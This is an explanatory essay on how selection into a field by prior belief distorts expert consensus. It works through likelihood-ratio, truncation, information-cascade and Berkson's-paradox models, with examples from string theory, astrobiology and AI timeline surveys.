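# Correcting expert opinion for selection on prior belief

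## How prior belief decides who becomes an expert

People who cannot judge a technical question themselves usually ask specialists and treat agreement among them as evidence about the answer. The quality of that evidence depends partly on how they became specialists. If they entered the field for reasons unrelated to its central claim, their agreement mostly reflects what they learned there. But people often take up a subject because they already find its premise plausible, and then some of the agreement existed before they began to study. This is *selection on belief*, in which a person's chance of joining a group depends on what they already believed about the question outsiders later ask the group.

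Prior belief probably influences who becomes a string theorist. String theory is a proposed account of the basic constituents of matter, and a physicist who thinks it hopeless will probably work on something else. A poll of string theorists therefore misses many of the physicists who considered the theory and decided not to pursue it. Similarly, belief in God is far more common among philosophers of religion than among philosophers in general, and the research group AI Impacts has argued that people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Such specialists may well be right, and they usually know far more than the people who chose other fields, but an outsider who wants to use their opinion still has to work out how much of it came from study rather than from prior belief.

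### Selection among rational people

In *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Emrik claims that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most heavily selected ones, even among experts who reason perfectly and share the same values and priors (a prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the evidence). The argument has three conditions. People come across different evidence, which Emrik calls evidential luck. They choose a field by something like the value of information, meaning how much they expect to gain from knowing the results of the research. And the research looks more valuable to them the more they accept the field's premises. As a result, people who happened to meet favourable evidence join more often than those who met unfavourable evidence.

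Emrik's condition about value fits fields that build on a premise. Someone who believes in homeopathy expects to gain a good deal by learning which remedy suits which illness, while someone who thinks it is nonsense gains nothing. A field that existed only to test its own premise would instead attract the undecided, because information about a yes-or-no question is worth nothing to a person who is already certain of the answer, whether yes or no.

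Random error in judging a field's value has a similar effect. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, describes the optimizer's curse: when people rank charitable causes by estimates that contain random error, they tend to have overestimated the causes at the top. A student who joins the research field that seems most important may have overestimated it for the same reason.

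One commenter on Emrik's essay rejected the string theory example, arguing that the mathematics is worth studying whether or not it describes our world, and that physicists reliably reach consensus once good evidence arrives. Emrik replied that physicists who find the theory true or meaningful are still more likely to study it. They disagree about people's motives for entering a field, and argument alone will not settle that.

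Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025), in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked scientists whether it is likely that at least basic life exists somewhere beyond Earth. Of the 521 astrobiologists who answered, 86.6% agreed, compared with 88.4% of 534 scientists in other fields. The astrobiologists were therefore no more likely to agree, although firm doubters may be scarcer in their field, since 0.4% of them strongly disagreed, against 2.4% of the other scientists. The team suggests that believers may not have been overrepresented because the survey counted as astrobiologists many people whose work does not presuppose life elsewhere, such as chemists who study how life began on Earth. If so, the strength of selection depends on how far a field's daily work presupposes its central claim.

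### Odds, likelihood ratios and the pool

A few definitions make the problem easier to handle. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Odds are another way to write it: a credence of 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2, one part for the claim and two against. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

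odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 2 and makes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 ends with odds of 2 to 2, an even chance. An observation that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

Chris Hallquist argues in *Trusting Expert Consensus* (2013) that if an outsider can predict what a group of experts will say from facts that have no bearing on whether it is true, the outsider learns nothing from hearing them say it. Hallquist's example is Biblical scholarship, where the scholars are overwhelmingly Christians and Jews and most train in seminaries. A majority with views favourable to Christianity would be unsurprising whatever the historical facts. "Learns nothing" is too strong when the prediction is only partly reliable, since a likelihood ratio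 near 1 still moves the odds a little.

The *pool* is everyone who could have become a specialist, whether or not they did, and an *entry belief* is the probability or estimate a person held on joining the field. Imagine a pool of 900 scientists who all start at even odds on some claim. Each independently sees one clue, which has a two-thirds chance of favouring the correct answer, so a clue favouring the claim has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the claim is true, about 600 scientists see a clue that favours it and rise to odds of 2 to 1, a credence of 67%, while about 300 see a clue against it and fall to 33%. If the claim is false, the numbers are reversed. Now suppose that only scientists above 50% join the field. Every member then has an entry belief of 67%, whether the claim is true or false. None of the scientists has reasoned badly, but an outsider who polls the members as if they were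 a random sample of the 900 makes a mistake.

The entry rule in this example produces *truncation*, meaning an observer sees only the values on one side of a cutoff. Real fields seldom have such a sharp cutoff. Belief makes people more likely to enter, but a few doubters join anyway.

Entry beliefs matter because the same credence can rest on very different amounts of learning. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in *Ingroup Deference*. Half of a population are sceptics who start at 1/3 on some claim, and half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. Everyone knows that one woman has done some research, which had an 80% chance of turning up nothing, a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6 in a person's credence, and a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall. She now reports a credence of 1/2. She is either an enthusiast who found nothing or a sceptic who found support for the claim, and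 the first is eight times as probable. An onlooker who cannot tell which she is should therefore raise his credence by one-ninth of 1/6, or 1/54. If he knows that she began as a sceptic, he should raise it by the full 1/6, because her move from odds of 1 to 2 to even odds implies a likelihood ratio of 2. If he knows that she began as an enthusiast, he should not change his credence.

Trammell's general policy, based on this, is to move towards a group if its unusual view comes more from learning than a quick look would suggest, and away from it if the view was unusual from the start. The policy treats starting beliefs as differences of temperament that carry no evidence, but in Emrik's setting they do carry some. When everybody shares a prior, a person's belief on joining reflects the evidence they had already seen. The outsider's difficulty is that the people who saw contrary evidence are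 working somewhere else.

### The reply from Aumann's agreement theorem

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* at first claimed that the paradox holds among perfectly rational researchers, without mentioning shared priors. A commenter answered that if the researchers' rationality is common knowledge, a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann defeats evidential luck. Common knowledge of a fact is a demanding condition, because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current credences in some event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

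The proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. The first person's information divides this set into cells. Her credence in the event must be the same in every cell, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so her credence across the whole set is the same too. The same reasoning applies to the second person, whose cells make up the same set. Since the two share a prior, they must give the event the same probability over that set.

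Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If the 900 imaginary scientists did the same, they would find some 600 favourable clues and 300 unfavourable ones, or the reverse. The surplus of 300 clues would give odds of about 2^300 to one, so believers and doubters alike would be almost certain of the right answer, and selection into the field would no longer matter.

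Another commenter pointed out that rational people might start from different priors, and Emrik added shared priors to the essay's assumptions. Emrik also replied that the theorem helps only if researchers share every belief with everyone else faster than they form new ones. That overstates what the theorem requires. As Trammell stresses, it is enough for the two parties to share their credences on the disputed claim, without sharing everything else they know.

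Those credences must be common knowledge, however, and Aumann shows that the result fails when two people merely know each other's credences. You also can't tell from a credence alone how much evidence it rests on. Suppose each person tosses the coin four times, and one sees three heads while the other sees three tails. Their credences are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as after a single toss. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each has some reason to give more weight to his own. Aumann's result implies that their credences would eventually match if they kept exchanging them, but people outside a field rarely have such an exchange with people inside it, and students choose their fields long before they could have one.

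Experts can also agree on a credence that is far from what their combined evidence supports. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) describes a hypothesis with two rivals, all three equally probable at the start. One expert has privately ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so between them they have proved the hypothesis. Each reports a credence of 1/2. If both know that their information is complementary, both report 1 in the next round. If they wrongly believe that they have ruled out the same rival, they stay at 1/2. If they are unsure how far their information overlaps, they can settle at about 0.69.

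The theorem therefore narrows Emrik's claim, but the problem remains. Specialists and outsiders cannot openly disagree for long if they share priors and have common knowledge of this and of each other's rationality. When they do keep disagreeing, as they do over the dangers of AI, at least one of those assumptions has failed, and differences in priors or reasoning, as well as in evidence, can then influence which fields people enter. Trammell adds that outsiders' disbelief is itself evidence. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for and against Sikhism best, but they should still learn something from the many people who found it too implausible to look into.

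### Entry, learning and social pressure

Specialists can differ from other people because of who entered the field, what they learned afterwards, or pressure from colleagues and teachers to hold a view. Carl Shulman, in *Meme Lineages and Expert Consensus*, gives a medical example of social influence. Caesarean section rates differ dramatically between regions of the United States, apparently because new doctors adopt the customs of the places where they train. Shulman proposes comparing the beliefs of PhD applicants, admitted students and graduates with those of their peers elsewhere. A gap already present among applicants suggests that the difference comes from who enters. If students drift during the degree towards whatever their own advisers believe, that suggests they are inheriting views more than learning from evidence. Surveys can add another selection effect, because people choose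 whether to answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, lists this among its limitations. The rest of the discussion covers what to do about entry.

### The pool's average view and the truth

People easily confuse two possible targets of a correction for entry. One is what the average person who could have entered the field would believe if taught what the specialists know. The other is whether the claim is true.

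If the members of the imaginary field make a shared finding with a likelihood ratio of 2, they rise from odds of 2 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. The doubters who stayed out would rise only from 33% to 50% if they learned of the same finding. Across the whole pool, the average informed credence is 70% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Replacing 80% with a figure in that range corrects for who joined the field but doesn't settle whether the claim is true. An outsider who began at even odds and knows the entry rule, but not how many people joined, should count only the shared finding and arrive at 2 to 1, or 67%.

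In this example the outsider's answer is close to the pool's average because the pool started from reasonable beliefs. If the whole pool shared an error, a perfect correction for entry would restore that error. The average can also be far too close to 50%. If every scientist saw all 900 clues, they would be practically certain, but the average of their separate credences would still be 60% or 70%.

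The astrobiology survey shows the same gap in a real field. Astrobiologists and other scientists agreed at almost the same rate, so a correction for entry would barely change the figure of 86.6%. Vickers and colleagues still place only "at least moderate" confidence in the claim, because they use a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that rates agreement and evidence separately, and direct evidence of life elsewhere is lacking. A reviewer objected that even this was too high, since there was effectively no evidence. The team then asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology, who may themselves have been selected on prior belief, to score the evidence, including indirect evidence. After about twenty minutes, they gave it 7 out of 10.

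## What agreement is worth when only believers joined

In the imaginary pool of 900 scientists, twice as many people join the field if the claim is true as if it is false. Counting the members would therefore have been very informative, even though polling them was useless. A survey of a field's members usually leaves out the people who could have joined and didn't, so it misses most of this evidence.

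### Counting the people who joined

Suppose 100 people start at even odds on some claim. Each gets a private signal, "yes" or "no", which is right 60% of the time. For someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one person's signal doesn't help predict another's. Everyone who gets a "yes" joins the field, and the rest don't. Whether the claim is true or false, a survey will find that all the members think it is probably true, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 for an outsider who knows how people joined.

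The number of members is another matter. A person has a 60% chance of joining if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each person who joins contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each person who stays out contributes 1/1.5, which cancels the contribution of one member. The ratio for the whole pool is therefore

1.5^(number who joined − number who stayed out)

If 60 people join, this is 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the claim. If 40 join, it is about 3,300 to 1 against. If 50 join, the outsider learns nothing. This is a simple case of *truth-tracking entry*, where people are more likely to join a field if its central claim is true.

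A reader who takes the members for a random sample would multiply the odds by 1.5 for each one. With 60 members, this gives odds of about 37 billion to 1, which are far too high but favour the correct conclusion. With 40 members, it gives 11 million to 1 in favour of a claim that is almost certainly false. *Trusting Expert Consensus* recommends that non-experts almost always let an overwhelming consensus swamp any other evidence they have. That is reasonable advice when a group's members joined for unrelated reasons, but in this pool the consensus is overwhelming whether the claim is true or false.

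Each member is right to be 60% sure after a single "yes", but an outsider who knows that 40 of the 100 joined should still be almost certain that all 40 are wrong.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) traces the formula to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied how often juries reach the right verdict. If each juror is independently right with probability *p*, and *m* is the majority's lead in votes, the likelihood ratio of the vote is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*m*. For a given *p*, the ratio depends only on the lead, not on the proportion. A jury that splits 507 to 493, a lead of 14, therefore gives stronger evidence than one that votes 12 to 0. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratios are about 290 and 130. In the entry model, the people who stayed out are jurors whose votes nobody recorded, so the survey shows a 60 to 40 vote as 60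 to 0.

List also points out that Condorcet's version left out the prior. Someone who first gave the claim a one-in-a-thousand chance, then learned that 60 of the 100 had joined, should now give it a probability of about 77%.

### What an outsider has to know

The headcount is only useful to someone who knows how big the pool was. If the 60 members came from a pool of 120, the likelihood ratio is 1, but if they came from a pool of 140, it is 3,300 to 1 against the claim. Suppose an outsider thinks that pools of 100 and 140 are equally likely, whether or not the claim is true. Sixty members would then be a normal result if the claim is true and the pool is small, or if the claim is false and the pool is large, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, no better than a single person's signal. Real pools are usually harder to measure than this. It isn't obvious, for example, how to count the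 people who could have become string theorists.

People also join or stay out for reasons unrelated to the claim. If half of those who get a "yes" go into other work, about 30 people join when the claim is true and about 20 when it is false. Finding 30 members now gives a ratio of only about 17, because a person's absence is weaker evidence against the claim.

Suppose instead that everyone with a "yes" joins, and that half of those with a "no" join too because the field pays well. About 80 people now join if the claim is true and about 70 if it is false. A field of 60 members, which was strong evidence for the claim under the original rule, is now evidence against it at about 3,700 to 1, because even a false claim would normally attract more than 60 people. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, make the same point about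 votes. An answer that 60% of people choose may still be wrong, because perhaps 80% would have chosen it if it were right. Interpreting an observed share requires comparing it with the shares expected if the answer is right and if it is wrong.

List's rule about the lead also does not apply here. It requires the signal to be equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, and an entry rule that admits 80% in one case and 70% in the other does not meet that requirement. So the total number of people matters as well as the lead.

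Doubters who join for the salary have one advantage for an outsider, who can ask them what they think. The field will have about 60 believers and 20 doubters if the claim is true, and about 40 believers and 30 doubters if it is false. An outsider who finds 60 believers and 20 doubters gets a likelihood ratio of about 250 in favor of the claim from the proportions alone, without knowing the size of the pool. The outsider still has to know how much more likely believers were than doubters to join, and the doubters have to answer honestly.

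### When only people with short estimates join

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no. One example is a *timeline estimate*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People who expect this soon are plausibly more likely to go into the field. Suppose the estimates in a pool of people are normally distributed, with a mean of 25 years from now and a standard deviation of 10 years, and only people with estimates under 20 years join.

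The cutoff lies 5 years below the mean, which is half a standard deviation, so *z* = −0.5. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. For *z* = −0.5 these are 0.309 and 0.352, so about 31% of the pool joins.

To find the members' average, one multiplies each value below the cutoff by the height of the curve there, adds up the results, and divides by the share of people below the cutoff. The slope of the standard curve at any point *x* is −*x*φ(*x*), so the sum comes to exactly −φ(*z*). In years, the averages are

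inside: 25 − 10 × 0.352/0.309 = 13.6

outside: 25 + 10 × 0.352/0.691 = 30.1

The members' average is 11.4 years below the pool's. The average among those who didn't join is 5.1 years above the pool's, because everyone with a short estimate joined. The gap between the two groups is therefore 16.5 years.

The 16.5-year gap in this example comes from who joined, since nobody has learned anything since joining, though someone who trusts the specialists may credit it to their superior knowledge. The outsiders are a selected group too, so someone who distrusts the specialists and replaces 13.6 with 30.1 overshoots the pool's average by five years. The members' shift equals the gap multiplied by the share of the pool that stayed out, here 16.5 × 0.69. This holds for any distribution of estimates, because the averages of the two groups, weighted by size, combine to give the average of the pool.

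The size of the outsiders' shift depends on how many people join:

| Only people below this estimate join | Share who join | Average inside | Average outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 5.6 years | 26.4 years | 20.8 years |
| 20 years | 31% | 13.6 years | 30.1 years | 16.5 years |
| 30 years | 69% | 19.9 years | 36.4 years | 16.5 years |

A survey of the people outside a field gives nearly the right answer when the field takes in only a small part of its pool, because those people are then close to a random sample of the pool. They are the unusual ones if the field takes in most of it.

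Selection also makes the members agree with each other more than the pool did. With a cutoff at 20 years, the standard deviation of their estimates is 5.2 years instead of 10. An outsider could easily mistake this for the convergence one expects when people study the same evidence.

An outsider who knows the cutoff and the share who joined can calculate the mean for the whole group, including those who didn't join. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie more than half a standard deviation below the mean. The mean must therefore be half a standard deviation above the 20-year cutoff, or 25 years if the standard deviation is 10. If the standard deviation is unknown, the outsider can calculate it from the members' average. The lowest 31% of a normal distribution averages 0.64 standard deviations below the cutoff. The members' average is 6.4 years below the cutoff, so the standard deviation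 must be 10 years.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of the pool the outsider believes joined. If the members' average is still 13.6 years but the outsider believes that only 16% joined, the same calculation puts the pool's mean at about 32 years. If the outsider believes that half joined, the pool's mean is 20 years. The members' average is the same in all these cases, so the outsider has to learn the share from somewhere else.

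The correction also depends on how sharp the cutoff is. Suppose 60% of the people with estimates under 20 years join, and 20% of the people with longer ones. The share who join is still almost the same, at 32%, but the members' average is now 20.6 years, only 4.4 years below the pool's. An analyst who assumed a sharp cutoff and added back 11.4 years would get 32, which is further from the pool's average than the uncorrected figure. In practice the analyst could notice the mistake, because many members would have estimates above 20 years, which a sharp cutoff rules out. The bell curve is also a simplification. It gives 0.6% of the pool negative estimates, and a distribution with a long tail of late dates would probably fit better. Statisticians can fit such models to real data, but they also need some information about the people who didn't join.

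### Several filters in a row

People usually hear the case for a field's central claim in stages and can give up at any of them. Philip Trammell describes the result in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in a LessWrong post of the same title. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and listens to a round of arguments. Each argument seems as strong as it is, plus or minus some random error. People who find it too weak drop out with their objection, and the others hear another round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, but only people convinced by the earlier arguments ever heard the deeper ones.

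Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and a fifth of the remaining readers drop out at each step. Their number falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. About a third finish, and all of them are convinced.

When these 328 people argue with someone who dropped out at the second step, they can truthfully reply that four out of five people who considered that step found it sound, since 640 of the 800 who heard it accepted it. They can give the same reply to each of the 672 people who left, whichever step that person rejected. Trammell finds this especially disturbing because each objection looks like a minority view, although two-thirds of the readers rejected some step.

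A sound argument would also lose people, since each of them judges it with some error, so the losses don't show that the claim is false. As with the 100 people and their signals, the evidence is the number who finish. Suppose we knew that a true claim loses 20% of its readers at each step and a false one loses 30%. Then 33% would finish if the claim were true and 17% if it were false, and if 33 out of 100 readers finished, the likelihood ratio would be about 2,300 to 1 in favour of the claim. Nobody has figures like these for a real intellectual movement, and few movements keep track of the people who read one essay and lost interest.

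Trammell also says that most people chosen at random and forced to hear all the arguments would not be persuaded. In the example, this holds only if most dropouts would have stayed unconvinced. A later argument might have answered their objection, and if slightly more than a quarter of the 672 dropouts had been persuaded this way, more than half of the original readers would have ended up as believers.

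Interviews with people who had not sought out the arguments provide a little evidence on this. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented some reasons to worry about advanced AI, and discussed their reactions. As Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 30 of them said at some point that AI with roughly the full range of human abilities would never arrive, but 9 of these 30 also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Of the 58 people whom Gates asked whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes, although Gates notes that selection in who got this question inflates the figure. This suggests that people who object to an early step in the argument sometimes reconsider, but changing one's mind about something in an hour's conversation is much less than accepting the whole argument.

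### Whether the steps are independent

If a fifth of the remaining readers drop out at each of five steps, about a third will finish, whether or not people's judgments of different steps are independent. Independence matters when someone uses the finishers' reactions to guess what everyone else would have thought. In the example, 410 people heard the fifth step and 328 of them, or 80%, accepted it. Acceptance among all the original readers could be anywhere from 33% to 92%, depending on how many of the 590 who had already left would have accepted the step.

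High agreement on each step of an argument can also overstate agreement with the whole. Suppose a survey asks a random sample about five steps separately, and 80% accept each one. If the judgments are independent, about 33% accept the whole argument. If the same people reject every step, 80% accept it. If a different fifth of the sample rejects each step, nobody accepts all five.

Gates's interviews suggest that the steps are not independent, at least for the argument about AI risk. Thinking that human-level AI will happen was close to a prerequisite for being concerned about its dangers, and researchers who expected it earlier tended to be more interested in working on the problem. Part of this may be due to logic rather than temperament. Someone who thinks such systems are impossible has little reason to care how they would behave, but might still accept the later steps if convinced of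 the first.

A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* raised an objection that also concerns independence. If believers are just the people who happened to accept every step, one more good counterargument should change the minds of a substantial share of them. But people who hold strange minority views don't usually change their minds so easily, and are if anything unusually hard to persuade. The commenter concluded that they mostly came to their views through systematic biases, though perhaps a few were merely unlucky in their reasoning.

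In the example, this could mean that a quarter of the readers would accept anything of the kind, while the other three-quarters accept each step with a probability of 73%. A fifth of the readers still drop out at the first step. But receptive people make up more and more of those who remain, so only 12% of the remaining readers drop out at the fifth step, and 41% finish instead of 33%. A new counterargument as strong as the earlier ones would then remove about a tenth of the believers instead of a fifth. A steady dropout rate suggests luck, while a falling one suggests differences between people, although it would also fall if the later arguments were better.

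Another commenter found the process too abstract and put more weight on the quality of the objections. This person had read replies to the arguments about AI risk for about four years and became more convinced, partly because so many critics seemed not to understand the main points. That is some evidence, but it is weaker than it may seem, because people who leave early never hear the later arguments, so critics of a false claim will often sound badly informed too. Noosphere89 adds that large differences in ability make the problem worse, since a few people may see something true that almost nobody else can follow, and outsiders can't tell them apart from a group produced by a filter.

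Some people, however, know a field's arguments without ever having joined it. A third commenter observed that people looking for the world's most important cause study the cases for many candidates but can accept at most one. They are useful to anyone judging a field they rejected, because they heard the later steps of its argument without having to believe the earlier ones.

### When entrants share their sources

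The likelihood ratio in the yes-or-no model is as large as 3,300 because each of the 100 people has their own signal. Suppose instead that they rely on only ten sources, such as books or teachers, with ten people to each source, and that each source is right 60% of the time. If six of the sources favour the claim, 60 people join. The lead is then two sources instead of 20 people, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5^2, or 2.25. Any two people in the pool have only a 1 in 11 chance of sharing a source, but this slight dependence removes nearly all of the evidence.

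Suppose an outsider knows that X believes a claim, and then learns that Y believes it too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that Y's belief adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees in both cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Examples include a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour.

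To add evidence, Y must have some chance of catching X's mistakes. Y might have run a separate experiment, or started from X's reasons and looked hard for problems with them. Goldman thinks this is often a fair assumption about scientists, who have reason to criticise each other. But two people who work in the same area have often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other.

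In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' opinions can count as evidence if they chose their leader well. If a thousand people compared the past predictions of several forecasters and most settled on the same one, their choice is evidence that she is reliable, even though their agreement with her next forecast adds nothing to the forecast itself. An outsider who has already checked her record learns much less from their choice.

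People can also lose their independence by watching who joins. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal and sees all the earlier decisions. Ann follows her own signal. If she adopts, Bob adopts too if his signal is favourable and tosses a coin if it is not. If both adopt, Carol does too, whatever her signal, because two earlier adoptions outweigh it. Her decision therefore carries no information, and the people after her are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

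If the 100 people in the pool decide about joining in this way, all 100 join whenever the first two do. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% if it is false, so everyone joining has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of the claim. If all 100 had decided privately and joined, the ratio would be 1.5^100.

A reward for agreeing weakens the evidence further, though its effect on the final consensus is less simple. In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) study a sequence of people who each endorse one of two accounts of an event. Endorsing the true account has a value of 1, and endorsing one of the accounts brings an extra reward, such as approval from colleagues or a better career, whether or not it is true. If the reward is worth 0.2, a person endorses the other account only when at least 60% sure of it, so somebody who gives the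 rewarded account a 41% chance will still endorse it. The reward therefore makes each endorsement of the rewarded account weaker evidence for it and each endorsement of the other account stronger evidence.

Gradwohl and colleagues prove that if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence, a larger reward makes a false consensus on the favoured account more likely and any consensus on it less reliable. Without this condition, the opposite can happen. In one of their examples, the reward makes an early endorsement so unconvincing that it no longer starts a cascade by itself, and people keep using their own evidence longer. A large enough increase in the reward is still harmful. These results assume that everyone knows about the reward and allows for it, and an outsider who doesn't allow for it will trust the consensus too much.

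Forecasts about AI offer a real example of shared sources. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a related site, named up to three people whose timeline estimates they relied on most. Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the question, each at least twice as often as they gave any other answer. Two of the next four names were Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, whose views the survey's organisers considered so closely related to Cotra's that they grouped the three together.

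We cannot tell from the survey how many independent estimates the 91 respondents represent, because they were volunteers and were not asked how much weight they gave to each source. The number could be lower than it looks. One commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources relied on the popular ones, and another exchange raised the possibility that people said they had a view of their own because it sounds better. The organisers also found the boundary between borrowed and independent estimates vague, since respondents could differ over how much checking makes a borrowed estimate their own.

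A related post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, recommends that people say where their numbers come from. In one of its model answers, the speaker has put their own figures into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought, but hasn't studied the report enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. In another, the speaker admits to using Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about the question most. An outsider could use such labels to group the estimates by source before counting them, so that ten people who had all copied Cotra's date would count as one estimate.

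## Fields that admit people for skill or for conviction

In the models above, people enter a field mainly because of their beliefs. Many fields also recruit people for their ability, whatever they think of the central claim. If either trait is enough to get in, ability and belief become correlated among the members even when they are unrelated in the pool. This effect is called *Berkson's paradox*. It can make a field's doubters look much abler than its believers, which gives outsiders a bad reason to side with the doubters.

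### Berkson's hospital patients

Joseph Berkson, who headed medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic, warned in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) against treating hospital patients as a sample of the general population. Downey recounts in *Jumping to Conclusions* that some doctors of the time removed gallbladders to treat diabetes because they thought it was related to gallbladder disease.

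Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, reproduce one of Berkson's imaginary populations, in which 1% of 10 million people have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gallbladder. The two conditions are unrelated, so the gallbladder rate is the same among diabetics as among everyone else. But in hospital, 28 of the 576 diabetics (4.9%) have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 1,326 of the 40,362 other patients (3.3%). A doctor who saw only the patients would think the conditions were related.

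The error can also go the other way. In Downey's simplified version, the two conditions are as common as in Berkson's population. The chance of being in hospital is 1% for a person with neither condition, 5% for a person with one, and 9.75% for a person with both. Among the hospital's patients, 5.7% of those with diabetes have an inflamed gallbladder, against 13.4% of those without. People without diabetes need some other reason to be in hospital, and an inflamed gallbladder is a common one.

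Epidemiologists draw both cases as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

diabetes → being in hospital ← gallbladder disease

A shared effect of two causes is called a *collider* because two arrowheads meet at it in a causal diagram. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Collider scope* (2017) with a bell that rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. Studying only hospital patients is like studying only the tosses that rang the bell.

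Whether the false correlation is positive or negative depends on how the two causes combine. Nguyen and colleagues measure it with an odds ratio, here the odds of having one trait among people who have the other, divided by the same odds among people who don't. An odds ratio of 1 means no relation. Selection multiplies the odds ratio in the population by

(chance of getting in with neither trait × chance with both) / (chance with only the first × chance with only the second)

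For Downey's hospital this factor is 0.01 × 0.0975 / (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.39, and for Berkson's it is about 1.5. The factor is 1 if the traits' effects multiply, for example if each trait makes a person four times as likely to get in and both together make it sixteen times as likely. The correlation is negative if having both traits helps less than that, and positive if it helps more.

### Skill, conviction and the entry rule

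In a hypothetical pool of 100 people, 20 are skilled and 20 are convinced of a field's central claim. Skill and conviction are independent, so 4 people have both, 16 have only skill, 16 have only conviction and 64 have neither. The field admits anyone with at least one of the two.

The field admits 36 people, of whom 20, or 56%, are skilled. Only 4 of the 20 convinced members (20%) are skilled, while all 16 doubters are, because doubters could get in only through skill. The pool contains 80 doubters, and the 64 unskilled ones were not admitted. If they are counted, 20% of doubters are skilled, the same rate as among the convinced members.

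Other entry rules give quite different results in the same pool:

| Who joins | Share of the pool that joins | Members who are convinced | Convinced members who are skilled | Unconvinced members who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with skill or conviction | 36% | 56% | 20% | 100% |
| Anyone with conviction | 20% | 100% | 20% | No such members |
| Anyone with skill | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
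| Only people with both | 4% | 100% | 100% | No such members |
| 5% of people with neither, 20% with one, 80% with both | 13% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a field admits people for conviction alone, skill is exactly as common among its members as in the pool. If it requires both skill and conviction, every member has both, so the two traits can't be correlated among members. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the correlation then appears among the people who were not admitted. None of the 16 convinced people outside the field is skilled, compared with 16 of the 80 unconvinced ones, so the claim would seem to have only incompetent supporters outside the field.

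Berkson's paradox requires two traits, whereas the truncation in the earlier model of timeline estimates needs only one and shifts the members' average opinion directly. A field that admits people for conviction alone raises the share of believers from 20% in the pool to 100% among members, without creating any correlation between conviction and skill. Under the last rule in the table, skill and conviction each make a person four times as likely to join. Half the members are then believers, but believers and doubters are equally skilled. A field that admits people for either trait has both a shifted average and a correlation between the traits, and correcting one does not correct the other.

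### When skill and conviction are matters of degree

Real recruiters usually treat skill and conviction as matters of degree. They may admit a very able sceptic as well as a fairly able person with some enthusiasm. One way to model this is to give everyone a score for each trait, add the two, and admit people whose total is above a cutoff.

Suppose the scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The cutoff narrows the spread of the totals, but it has no effect on the spread of the differences between a person's two scores. If the variance of the totals (the square of their standard deviation) falls to a fraction *v* of its original value, the correlation between skill and conviction among the members is

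(*v* − 1)/(*v* + 1)

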